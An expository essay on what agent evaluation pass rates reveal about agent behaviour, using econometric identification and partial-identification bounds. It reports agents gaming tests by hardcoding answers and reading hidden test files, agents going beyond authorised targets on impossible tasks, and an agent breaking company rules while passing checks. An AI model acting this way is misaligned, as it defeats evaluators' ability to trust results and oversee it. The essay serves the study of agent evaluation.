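# Whether agent evaluation scores can distinguish behaviourally different AI agents

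## Agents, trajectories and scores

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. The agent works one step at a time, and the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Engineers call the software the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, controls how much of the run's history the model receives, and limits time and cost. Developers and outside researchers mostly evaluate an agent by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The resulting percentage is an outcome score, which depends only on how the runs ended.

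Agents that work in very different ways can get the same percentage score. The score therefore supports only some conclusions about how an agent behaves, and it takes some care to work out which.

An agent's score measures a model and its harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the thing under test as this combination. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a game in which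 no frontier model on the leaderboard gets past the first level, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six with OpenAI's own harness. Scores from different harnesses are easily confused. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from The Next Web, explains that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used two different harnesses, and acknowledges that the outlet had printed it too.

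### From a task to a percentage

Coding agents are the clearest example because software is easy to check by machine. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a collection of real faults from public code repositories, shows a run of an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The task came from a user of scikit-rf, a Python library for radio engineering, who had noticed that two lines meant to prevent division by zero in a plotting function tested the variable x instead of y.

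The agent received the user's text and a command line inside a copy of the library. It searched for the function and found it at line 4,830 of a file of more than 8,500 lines. It opened the file there, saw that the code matched the complaint, and replaced x with y in both lines. It then listed directories until it found the tests, ran the package's whole test suite, reported no new errors and declared the change safe to submit. Its instructions had recommended writing a script to reproduce any reported error before changing the code, but the agent did not write one. In its closing checklist, it explained that the fault was a logic mistake and that reproduction was "via code inspection".

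The trajectory of such a run is its full record, with every command, every response and the agent's remarks in between. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness for this kind of work, describes two products of each run, the trajectory and a patch, which lists the lines the agent added or deleted. Only the patch is graded.

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, write the procedure down in symbols, which in slightly simplified form run as follows. A task consists of an initial codebase R, a description q of the problem, and a verifier V, which is a set of tests. Given R and q, the agent produces a trajectory

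τ = (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ),

where each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed in response. The trajectory leaves the codebase in a final state R′. The task counts as resolved if V(R′) = 1, which requires that every test that failed at the start now passes and that every test that passed at the start still does.

V takes only R′ as input, so the trajectory affects the verdict only through the final state of the code. The tests can also be narrow. In another *SWE-rebench* task, from a small library called typedflow, the test that has to go from failing to passing differs from the old version by one added line, which checks that a single stored value equals 1.

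The same is true outside programming. For a flight-booking agent, Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of whether the agent ends the conversation by saying it has booked the flight.

To get from verdicts to a score, evaluators run the agent on N tasks, K times each because its behaviour varies between runs, and compute

score = (number of runs with V(R′) = 1) ÷ (N × K).

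*SWE-rebench* ran each model five times on each of 294 tasks, so each model's results combine 1,470 verdicts. Tan and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of the same type, and ran each three times. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.2%, or about 511 of 600 runs. With about 25 calls to the model per run, that score summarises roughly 15,000 decisions by the agent.

### What drops out on the way

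Most people want to know about the agent's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action in every situation it could meet. Nobody can write this rule out. An evaluator sees trajectories, which show what the policy did in the situations that came up, and then reduces them to a score. This process loses information at four points, and the scikit-rf run shows each of them.

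Running an agent on a limited set of tasks already leaves out what it would have done in other situations. In one run, the agent reported that the test suite raised no new errors. If a test had failed, the agent might have revised its edit, submitted it anyway, or altered the test, which its instructions forbade. We can't tell which from a run where this didn't happen. Repeating the task can show how the agent behaves only in situations that the task sometimes produces.

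Keeping only the final state discards the steps the agent took, including which files it read, what it tried and undid, and whether it reproduced the fault first. It also discards how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the agent used. In the results of Tan and colleagues, the scores of MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max differ by half a percentage point, but MiniMax M2.5 used about twice as many tokens per task.

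The verdict then reduces the final code to pass or fail. Two patches that pass the same tests both score 1, even if they handle untested inputs differently. Averaging the scores also hides which tasks the agent passed. *SWE-rebench* found tasks that only particular models ever solved, which could not be inferred from the models' percentages.

An evaluator can recover most of what a score leaves out, including which tasks the agent passed, the code it wrote and the steps it took, because harnesses save the trajectories. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize complains that benchmarks "usually only tell you if a model passed or failed", and describes going through 160 replays to see how two models had arrived at their very low scores. But saved runs don't show what an agent would have done in situations that never arose.

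### Same result, different agents

Behavioural scientists use the term "equifinality" when different processes reach the same end result. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the term to AI agents and introduces it with an example of two human negotiators. Both win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats.

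The paper's main software example is a debugging task with the metric "all tests pass". Agent A hardcodes the right answers for the failing cases. Agent B identifies the kind of mistake causing the failures and fixes it. Both agents pass. In the paper's notation, M(π_A) = M(π_B) although π_A ≠ π_B, where π is an agent's policy and M is the metric.

The instructions that *SWE-rebench* gives its agents include a toy bug that illustrates this. A script should print the first ten prime numbers, but its function for finding divisors stops one number too early, so 4, 6, 8 and 9 come out as primes. The instructions include the fix Agent B would make, which extends the search by one and corrects the function for all numbers. Agent A could instead make the function reject 4, 6, 8, 9, 15 and 25 as special cases. Both scripts would then print the same ten primes, from 2 to 29, and pass a test that compares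 the printed output, although Agent A's function would still accept 35 as prime.

In a customer-service scenario from the same paper, the metric is whether the customer gives a "satisfied" rating. One agent asks questions, acknowledges the customer's frustration and works towards a solution, while the other immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund. Both get the rating, though the second may encourage opportunistic complaints.

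These cases differ in what evidence is needed to tell the agents apart. Anyone who reads Agent A's patch will see the list of exceptions, and Cherep and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own version. The negotiators' discount does not reveal the threats, so one needs a record of the conversation. In a harder case, two agents could leave matching records on every task in the evaluation and behave differently only in circumstances that the evaluation does not include.

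Whether a difference in process matters depends on how the score will be used. Anthropic's engineers advise that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. They found that checks for a fixed sequence of steps were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers had not anticipated. This advice seems right but incomplete. Introducing their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues hold that evaluators must scrutinise the entire trajectory, for instance to learn whether the agent took shortcuts. The two positions are compatible, and Anthropic's guide also recommends reading transcripts. Cherep and colleagues still consider performance tests effective wherever the metric captures the property of interest.

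### What people use scores for

One use of scores is choosing a product. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of AI evaluation reports, and in its draft guidance on automated benchmarks it expects such reports to inform procurement. Software teams make a similar choice whenever a new model appears. Anthropic estimates that teams with their own evaluations can upgrade in days, while others need weeks of testing. Buyers want to know how well an agent will do their tasks, how much it will cost, and whether the work will remain usable. If both agents pass, a firm that has to maintain the code for years has good reason to prefer Agent B, but it can't tell the two apart by score.

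Developers also use evaluations to decide whether a system is fit for release. A high success rate is not enough for that decision, because a released agent will face situations that nobody scripted. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra therefore reports, alongside its task scores, a separate test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI built the test and produced these figures itself. A success rate cannot measure this kind of restraint on impossible tasks, because every agent that stays within bounds fails them.

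The third use, training new agents on the trajectories of existing ones, gets less attention and is perhaps the most demanding. Engineers use the outcome of each run to decide which trajectories to keep. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe a standard method of collecting many runs, discarding those that fail the tests, and training on the rest. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 50,000 single tasks and 3,000 chains of several tasks, in three different harnesses. Each run received a reward of 1 only if it passed every unit test, and the 40,820 passing runs became training data for a much smaller model.

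A new model trained on runs selected for success learns to imitate their actions, which the outcome does not record. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) warns that this filter may keep low-quality runs, since final success is its only signal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, list repetitive file inspection, unstable use of tools and long delays before the first edit as problems it can miss. They ranked 155,144 successful trajectories by the structure of the actions, which separated runs that the outcome could not, since all of them had succeeded. Models trained on the top-ranked runs did better on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on random or bottom-ranked ones.

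The filter also discards correct steps, because a failed run may contain many of them. Slinko and colleagues kept the failed runs, used a second model to find the erroneous steps, and trained only on the remaining steps. This raised the share of tasks resolved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% from discarding failed runs.

A buyer, a safety team and a training engineer may all consult the same percentage but need to know different things about the policy behind it. If an agent passes 80% of its runs, we know its pass rate, and we know that it passed by hardcoding answers in somewhere between 0% and 80% of all runs. The score may tell us nothing about what the agent does when a task turns out to be impossible. Which properties of an agent does a score fix, which does it limit to a range, and which does it leave open?

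## When a score determines a behavioural property

A score settles a question about an agent only if the answer is the same for every agent that could have earned that score. Cherep and colleagues make this precise. Let Π be the set of policies that an agent might have. An evaluation assigns each policy π a score M(π), here the pass rate that the agent would reach in the long run. The evaluator wants to know some behavioural property φ(π), such as how often the agent hardcodes answers. M does not identify φ if Π contains two policies π_A and π_B with

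M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

One such pair is enough. If there is no such pair, any two policies with equal scores share the property, and M identifies φ.

M identifies φ exactly when φ is a function of M, meaning that some rule f gives φ(π) = f(M(π)) for every policy π in Π. If such a rule exists, two policies with the same score have the same value of φ, so M identifies φ. Conversely, if M identifies φ, all policies with the same score m have the same value of φ. We can then define f(m) as that value for every score m that some policy attains.

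To show that a score settles a property, then, one writes down the formula. To show that it doesn't, one produces two agents. Three invented agents illustrate both:

| Agent | Runs passed by a general fix | Runs passed by hardcoding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| D | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| E | 30% | 50% | 80% |

The score M determines an agent's failure rate, 1 − M, and whether the agent clears a 75% threshold. It does not determine the share of runs with a general fix, because agents C and D have the same score but different shares.

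Whether a score determines a behavioural property can also depend on the score's value. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, distinguish properties that the data always determine from properties that the data determine only at particular values. For example, an agent that scores 0% has passed no runs by hardcoding, because it has passed no runs at all, but a score of 70% leaves open whether any of the passes came from hardcoding.

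### Supply, demand and the prankster

The idea comes from economics. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) name Working and Wright, who wrote in the 1910s and 1920s, as the first economists to raise the problem. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, gave it its name and a very clear example. Economists want to know how buyers and sellers of some good respond to its price, but they observe only the price p and the quantity q at which the two sides meet in each period. With made-up numbers, the true equations might be

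demand: q = 10 − 2p + u

supply: q = 1 + p + v,

where u and v are random shifts that average zero and that nobody observes. On average the market settles at a price of 3 and a quantity of 4, and the shifts scatter the observations around that point.

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and announces that the sum is demand:

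q = 7 − p + (2u + v)/3.

Every observed pair of price and quantity satisfies both true equations, so it also satisfies this one. The false curve slopes downwards, as a demand curve should. Mixing one sixth of demand with five sixths of supply gives an equally plausible supply curve, q = 2.5 + 0.5p plus a random shift. No amount of market data can show that these curves are false, even though the false demand curve halves buyers' true response to a price rise.

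Koopmans calls the true and false pairs of equations observationally equivalent because both generate the same probability distribution of the data. Two agents are equivalent in this sense under a given evaluation if both would generate the same probability distribution of data, so that running it more times would not tell them apart. C and D are equivalent under an evaluation that releases only the overall score, but not under one that also releases the patches.

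One curve can be determined from the data when something shifts only the other. Koopmans uses rainfall, which affects the harvest but, by assumption, not how much people want to buy, and which is unrelated to the hidden shifts. Suppose that a wet season adds 3 units to supply at every price. The average price drops from 3 to 2 and the average quantity rises from 4 to 6. Both points lie on the unchanged demand curve, so the slope between them is the true −2. The prankster's mixture can no longer pass for the demand equation, because it would include rainfall, which the model excludes from that equation. Determining the supply curve requires something that shifts only demand, and Koopmans uses consumers' income.

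Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, supplied a general test for models with a finite number of parameters. Under weak regularity conditions, the data can tell the true parameters from all nearby alternatives exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters change. Take an agent that passes by a general fix with probability g and by hardcoding with probability h, and an evaluator who sees only N independent pass-or-fail verdicts. The pass probability is s = g + h, and the information matrix for g and h is N/(s(1 − s)) times

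| | g | h |
|---|---|---|
| **g** | 1 | 1 |
| **h** | 1 | 1 |

The matrix's determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the matrix is singular. Raising h and lowering g by the same amount does not change the probability of any verdict.

Koopmans and Rothenberg asked when the data determine a single value. Charles Manski and others, whose ideas Basse and Bojinov formalise, later asked what range of values remains possible when the data do not.

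### More tasks do not help

The sample size N multiplies the whole information matrix, so increasing N leaves the determinant at zero. More data can make estimates more precise, but it can't make an unidentified property identifiable. This matters in practice because people usually respond to doubts about a benchmark by making it bigger.

Say an agent passes 70% of 500 tasks, with one run on each. If the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work we care about, the standard error of its pass rate is

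√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percentage points. With 5,000 tasks it falls to about 0.6 points, and with 50,000 to 0.2. By then we would know very precisely that C and D both score 70%. We still could not say which of them hardcodes more than half of its passes.

Koopmans used a thought experiment to separate identification from estimation. He imagined an investigator who knows the exact probability distribution of the data, which in practice can only be approximated. Any uncertainty that remains is a problem of identification, and any that this knowledge would remove is a problem of estimation. The equivalent for an agent is to suppose that we know its exact long-run pass rate.

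Sometimes the score identifies the property, but the evaluation is too small to measure it. Long-run scores, for example, show which of two agents has the higher pass rate. But if one agent passes 70% of tasks and another 69%, and each runs on its own sample of 500, the standard error of the difference is almost 3 points. The evaluator then needs more tasks, about 17,000 per agent to make a one-point gap twice its standard error. *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models* (Deistler and Seifert, 1978) gives conditions under which identifiability coincides almost everywhere with consistent estimability, meaning that estimates converge on the true value as data accumulate.

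Error bars on a leaderboard show how precisely a score has been measured, but not whether agents that behave differently could get the same score. A large benchmark with tight intervals can therefore look more informative about an agent's behaviour than it is.

### Which agents are possible

The definition refers to pairs of policies in Π, and so far Π has included every conceivable policy. A smaller Π contains fewer pairs that could have the same score but differ in the property. Assumptions restore identification by ruling out policies before anyone looks at the data. Koopmans's rainfall example likewise depends on the assumption that rain has no direct effect on demand.

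In the debugging scenario, the score determines the share of runs with a general repair if no admitted agent ever passes by special-casing the tested inputs. Every pass then comes from a general repair, so h = 0 and the share equals the score. This assumption removes D and E from Π and leaves C.

This assumption is convenient, but the score can't be used to check it. Basse and Bojinov, following Manski, call an assumption refutable if some possible observation would contradict it. No score would contradict this one, because honest agents could produce any score from 0% to 100%. A team that reads 70% as "70% general repairs" is relying on something other than the score for the claim that the repairs are general, perhaps reading patches or knowing how the developer trained the model.

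The team could instead try to make hardcoding impossible by hiding the grading tests from the agent. One requirement is that the hidden inputs include some that only a general repair handles, and they may not. In the toy program that mistakes 4, 6, 8 and 9 for primes, the only numbers between 30 and 100 that the faulty function gets wrong are 35 and 49. A test that tries a few random numbers from that range will probably miss both.

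The agent also has to be unable to find the hidden tests. *AgentSpy* (2026), which compares a method for monitoring agents with ordinary outcome testing, gives a reason to doubt that this condition holds. For this comparison it kept only tasks on which all three runs of an agent had passed every test, so outcomes could not separate the runs. Two human assessors then sorted the activity unrelated to the task. In six tasks, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash, the agent had read the benchmark's test files. In one run of a task about financial reports, it did so before writing its solution. An agent that has read the tests may still write a general program, but the evaluator can no longer infer this from its score.

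False assumptions are dangerous here because the result doesn't reveal that they are false. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) distinguishes a model's uniqueness from its correspondence to reality, and points out that a correctly identified model need not match the underlying structure. If we assume there is no hardcoding and then evaluate D, we get a single exact answer of 70% general repairs, which is 40 points too high.

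### What a behavioural test has to do

If the score does not identify φ and no believable assumption fixes that, the evaluator needs other data. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as an additional function B, derived from the agent's trajectories, such that

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B),

even though M(π_A) = M(π_B). Whenever two agents with the same score differ in the property, the test must give different results for them.

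The condition is equivalent to saying that if two agents have equal scores and B gives the same result for both, they share the property φ. This is the definition of identification with the pair (M, B) in place of M. If the condition also holds for agents with unequal scores, B identifies φ on its own. The definition therefore correctly states what a successful test achieves, but it doesn't explain how to build one, and several things that satisfy it are of little use.

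Setting B = φ meets the condition, but measuring φ was the original problem. The complete archive of trajectories also meets it, at least for properties that show in the trajectories. Any difference in hardcoding would appear somewhere in the archive, but so would differences in file names and in the wording of the agent's remarks. B must differ whenever φ does, but it may also differ when φ is the same. An evaluator who finds that B differs between two agents therefore can't yet conclude that φ does. That conclusion requires the rule that converts values of B into values of φ, and finding the rule requires some agents whose φ is already known.

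The condition is also very strict, since it covers every pair of policies in Π. For the debugging case, Cherep and colleagues suggest looking at the size of the edit, the complexity of its control structure and its level of abstraction. In the prime-number program, the general repair changes one line, and a list of exceptions also fits on one line. Two agents could therefore match on edit size and differ in how they fixed the bug, so this measure fails the definition. For customer service, they suggest checking whether the length of the conversation changes with the difficulty of the complaint. This measure also fails, because an agent could follow a script that includes longer small talk for longer complaints.

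I don't think this makes such measures worthless, and the paper claims only that they "can indicate" a difference. They are evidence about φ, and good evidence may be all that anyone can get. But they do not meet the standard the paper sets. A single counterexample is enough to refute a proposed test, but passing a few trials would not prove that it meets the standard, because no finite set of agents covers every pair in Π.

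Because B is derived from trajectories, without further assumptions it also can't show how an agent acts in situations that never arose, such as being given an impossible task. To observe that behaviour, the evaluator first has to change the tasks so that those situations arise.

### Four objections

A percentage score loses information about an agent's policy, but it can still determine some of the agent's behavioural properties. Identification concerns whether it determines the property someone needs, and the answer varies from property to property. In an example from Koopmans, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data do not determine how buyers respond to price, but they do determine how much last year's income matters relative to this year's. Finding this out requires working through the equations, because the general fact that data lose information doesn't show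 which properties can still be identified. Similarly, the same 70% score that leaves open whether an agent hardcodes determines its failure rate.

Evaluators could also report more scores. Extra scores never hurt identification, because if φ is a function of M₁, it is also a function of the pair (M₁, M₂). Suppose the evaluator reruns each submitted patch on fresh inputs such as 35 and 49, where hardcoded patches always fail, and reports a second pass rate. C then scores 70% and 70%, while D scores 70% and 30%, and the gap between the two rates is the share of patches that passed by hardcoding. The second score separates C and D because it tests for hardcoding. Splitting the original pass rate by programming language and difficulty would give dozens of scores, but C and D could match on all of them. In a shopping scenario from Cherep and colleagues, one agent recommends whatever has high ratings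 and another works out what the customer wants. Adding click-through rates to purchases does not separate these agents, because customers can't inspect all the alternatives and may click and buy either way.

Cherep and colleagues object to score vectors more broadly. They argue that many policies can attain the same vector, and that a property can be turned into a score only after someone has found a way to measure it. The second argument seems stronger to me. A vector that includes a good measure of hardcoding solves the problem, but that measure is itself a behavioural test.

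Cherep and colleagues argue that even someone who cares only about whether an agent delivers working code has reason to ask how it works, because the answer helps predict its results elsewhere. In their view, the objection that only results matter confuses a moral question, whether the ends justify the means, with a question about evidence. They cite work by Raffin and colleagues on simulated walking robots, in which a simple controller that ignores its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. Knowing in advance which controllers relied on sensors would therefore have been useful even to someone who cared only about whether the robots walked.

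People who care only about results usually mean results in use, and the benchmark score identifies those only if use resembles the benchmark closely enough. When it does, the objection that only results matter succeeds. For example, if a script has to print the first ten primes once and will never run again, the hardcoded version is as good as the general one. The objection also succeeds when we can measure the later results directly, because those measurements are better evidence than any inference from the agent's methods.

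The most serious defence of scores is that they rank models reliably. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, while granting most of the standard complaints about benchmarks. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to carry over. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building an image dataset as large as ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s, and as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

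This is strong evidence for image classifiers, and it explains how a field could make progress with numbers that meant little in themselves. It applies less well to today's agents, partly for reasons given in Hardt's essay. Language models train on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may outrank a better one because it trained on more material like the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also reorder the strong ones. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines a remedy that Hardt recommends, which is to train every model on the same task data before testing it. The paper speculates that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how much each model had already trained on that kind of task. Rankings can be fragile even without this problem. Cherep and colleagues cite a study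 by Voelcker and colleagues in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a simulated hopping task.

Even a perfectly stable ranking by success is a ranking by success. For it to order agents by some other property φ as well, a higher score would always have to go with more of φ:

M(π_A) > M(π_B) ⇒ φ(π_A) > φ(π_B).

If φ is the share of runs that end in a general repair, then φ is 70% for C and 30% for E. E still outscores C by 80% to 70%, and would presumably do so on many other benchmarks if their tests were equally easy to hardcode.

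## Bounds on what a score leaves undetermined

A score that does not determine a behavioural property may still rule out some of its values. If an agent scores 70%, for example, the share of runs it passed by hardcoding could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Econometricians call this range the identified set, which contains every value that fits both the data and the stated assumptions.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as a yes-or-no matter. If their data did not determine a quantity, they added enough assumptions to determine it, even when those assumptions were hard to defend. In the approach that Manski has developed since about 1990, researchers first use the data and assumptions that few people would dispute to find the set of values the quantity could take,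 and report that set. They then add stronger assumptions and show how much each one narrows the set. The data and assumptions partially identify a quantity if they confine it to a set that is smaller than the range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point.

### Successes that broke a rule

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs and breaks a rule in 40%, for example by opening files it has no permission to read. One team measured the successes and another measured the violations, and each published only its total. A buyer wants to know how many of the successes involved a violation.

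Call the two events S and V. The runs in which both happen are among the 40% with a violation, so they make up at most 40% of all runs. For the lower end, consider the runs in which at least one of the two happens. Adding 70% and 40% counts the overlap twice, so

P(S or V) = P(S) + P(V) − P(S and V).

The left side can't exceed 1, so P(S and V) is at least 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1. In general,

max(0, P(S) + P(V) − 1) ≤ P(S and V) ≤ min(P(S), P(V)).

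Between 10% and 40% of all runs were therefore successes with a violation. Dividing by 0.7 gives between 14% and 57% of the successes. The two published rates can't narrow this any further, because agents at both ends of the range would produce them:

| Out of 100 runs | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and broke the rule | 10 | 40 |
| Succeeded and kept the rule | 60 | 30 |
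| Failed and broke the rule | 30 | 0 |
| Failed and kept the rule | 0 | 30 |

These limits are called Fréchet bounds, after the probability theorist who published them in 1951, though Manski traces the idea to the logician George Boole a century earlier. They assume that both rates describe the same agent on the same kind of task. If the second team used harder tasks, its 40% may not apply to the runs behind the 70%.

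Multiplying the two rates gives 28% of all runs, or 40% of the successes, but this assumes that success and rule-breaking are independent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, applies the same bounds to safety controls that might fail together, and recommends using the bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 runs of a customer-service agent for a simulated phone company, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent passed the benchmark's own check in 225 runs and broke at least one of 19 company rules in 338. From these totals alone, the number of runs that did both could be anything from 107 to 225, or 48% to 100% of the successes. Huang had both verdicts for every run, and the actual number was 160, or 71%, close to the 167 expected if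 the two verdicts were independent.

Multiplying the totals assumes that breaking a rule and passing the check are independent. This works for the rules as a group but fails for one of them. In 30 runs, the agent restored a customer's phone line after reading that the contract had ended, which the rules forbid. If independence held, about 15 of these runs would have passed the check, but 22 did. A reader can't detect this failure from the totals alone.

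Huang proves that a limit on how often an agent fails puts no limit on how often it breaks rules, since an agent could succeed and break a rule in every run. If the buyer knew only the success rate, anywhere from 0% to 70% of runs could be successes with a violation. Knowing the violation rate as well narrows this range to 10% to 40%. Recording both verdicts for each run would give the exact share, and would take almost no extra work if the evaluators plan for it.

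The width of the range equals the smallest of P(S), P(V), 1 − P(S) and 1 − P(V). In the example, this is the 30% of runs that failed. An agent that succeeds in 98% of runs and breaks a rule in 5% must do both in 3% to 5% of runs, because at most 2% of runs can both fail and break a rule.

The bounds get weaker as the number of conditions grows. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers systems in which all m components must work. The chance that they all succeed is at least the sum of their success rates minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. If four components each succeed 75% of the time, the joint success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 75%. The paper calls such a lower bound "right and useless", and improves on it by measuring how often components succeed together. In one of its experiments, the lower bound on joint success was 25% with data on pairs of components and 41% with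 a richer set of joint measurements.

### Reading some of the runs

Suppose evaluators have transcripts of 1,000 successful runs but time to read only 200, and they find a violation in 20 of those. What share of the 1,000 contains a violation?

If nobody knows anything about the other 800, they could all be clean or could all contain a violation. The total is then between 20 and 820, or 2% to 82%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. Let z = 1 if someone read the run and z = 0 if nobody did. Then

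P(V | z = 1) P(z = 1) ≤ P(V) ≤ P(V | z = 1) P(z = 1) + P(z = 0).

Here the lower end is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the upper end adds the 0.8 of runs that nobody read.

The width of this range is the share of runs the evaluators did not read. The range is not a confidence interval, because it describes only these 1,000 runs and so contains no sampling error. If the evaluators collected 5,000 successful runs, read 1,000 and again found violations in a tenth of those they read, the range would still be 2% to 82%. Reading 500 of the original 1,000 would cut the width from 80 percentage points to 50. Reading all of them would determine the share of runs with violations, but only for these runs. Bounds on behaviour in new environments need a separate derivation, such as the one in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

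If the evaluators drew the 200 runs at random, however, the unread runs should resemble the read ones, and the best estimate is 10%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. With 1,000 runs drawn at random from 5,000, the interval would shrink to about 8% to 12%.

Statisticians say that data are missing at random if whether a result is observed is unrelated to its value. This is often hard to believe in surveys, because the people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree. Agent evaluators don't face refusals, so they can make the assumption true by randomly selecting the runs they read. If they instead read the first 200 of 1,000 runs, or the shortest 200, they have to take the assumption on trust. They can't refute it from those 200 transcripts, because it concerns the 800 they haven't read.

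There are also assumptions between complete ignorance and a random draw. Perhaps the evaluators first read the runs that looked most suspicious. They might then be willing to assume that the unread runs are no worse than the read ones, or at least not more than twice as bad:

| Assumption about the 800 unread runs | Share of all 1,000 with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 82% |
| Violations at most twice as common as in the read runs | 2% to 18% |
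| Violations at most as common | 2% to 10% |
| Violations exactly as common | 10% |

Each row of the table gives a more useful answer than the one above it but requires stronger assumptions. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Readers can stop at the last row whose assumptions they accept. Someone who distrusts the evaluators' sense of what looks suspicious can still accept the first row.

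Data can refute some assumptions. The 20 violations found rule out any claim that fewer than 2% of the 1,000 runs contain one. Assumptions that connect several datasets may also be testable. In an example from Manski, separate records from three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. An evaluator could combine three batches of tasks in the same way by assuming that the agent breaks the rule equally often in each. If the three ranges had no value in common, that assumption would be false.

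### Language models as readers

Evaluators who can't read 800 transcripts may ask language models to label which ones contain a violation. The models misjudge some runs, so the share they flag can differ from the true share, or prevalence, θ. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies what evaluators can infer about θ from these labels. It allows the models' errors to be related in any way, since models often learn from the same data and may make the same mistakes.

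Without further restrictions, the labels reveal nothing. Let u be a pattern of answers, such as "yes, yes, no" from three models. Let q₁(u) be the probability of this pattern when the true label is positive, and q₀(u) its probability when the true label is negative. The observed frequency of the pattern is

p(u) = θ q₁(u) + (1 − θ) q₀(u).

If the models answer the same way whatever the truth, q₁ and q₀ both equal p, and the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. The models could then agree on every item and the prevalence would still be completely unidentified. Assuming that positive items attract at least as many "yes" answers as negative ones does not help, because the numbers could still be equal. More items do not help either. Chen and colleagues prove that any 95% confidence interval that remains valid in all these cases must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

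What does help is knowing how accurate the models are, which requires a sample with known labels. Suppose that a model flags at least a share a of the true positives and clears at least a share b of the true negatives, and that it flags a share w of all items. The flagged items include at least aθ true positives, so w ≥ aθ. They include at most θ true positives and (1 − b)(1 − θ) false alarms, so w ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

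(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

where a lower end below 0 counts as 0 and an upper end above 1 counts as 1.

Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 chatbot responses that three older models had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had judged 65% of the responses toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and cleared 87.1% of the rest. From GPT-4 alone, the toxic share therefore lies between (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871 = 49.7% and 0.562/0.795 = 70.7%. The range depends on which records of the models' votes the evaluators kept:

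| Information used | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Number of "yes" votes per response | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| How often each named model said "yes" | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Full pattern of votes by named model | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Full pattern, with cautious estimates of each model's accuracy | 46.8% to 74.4% |

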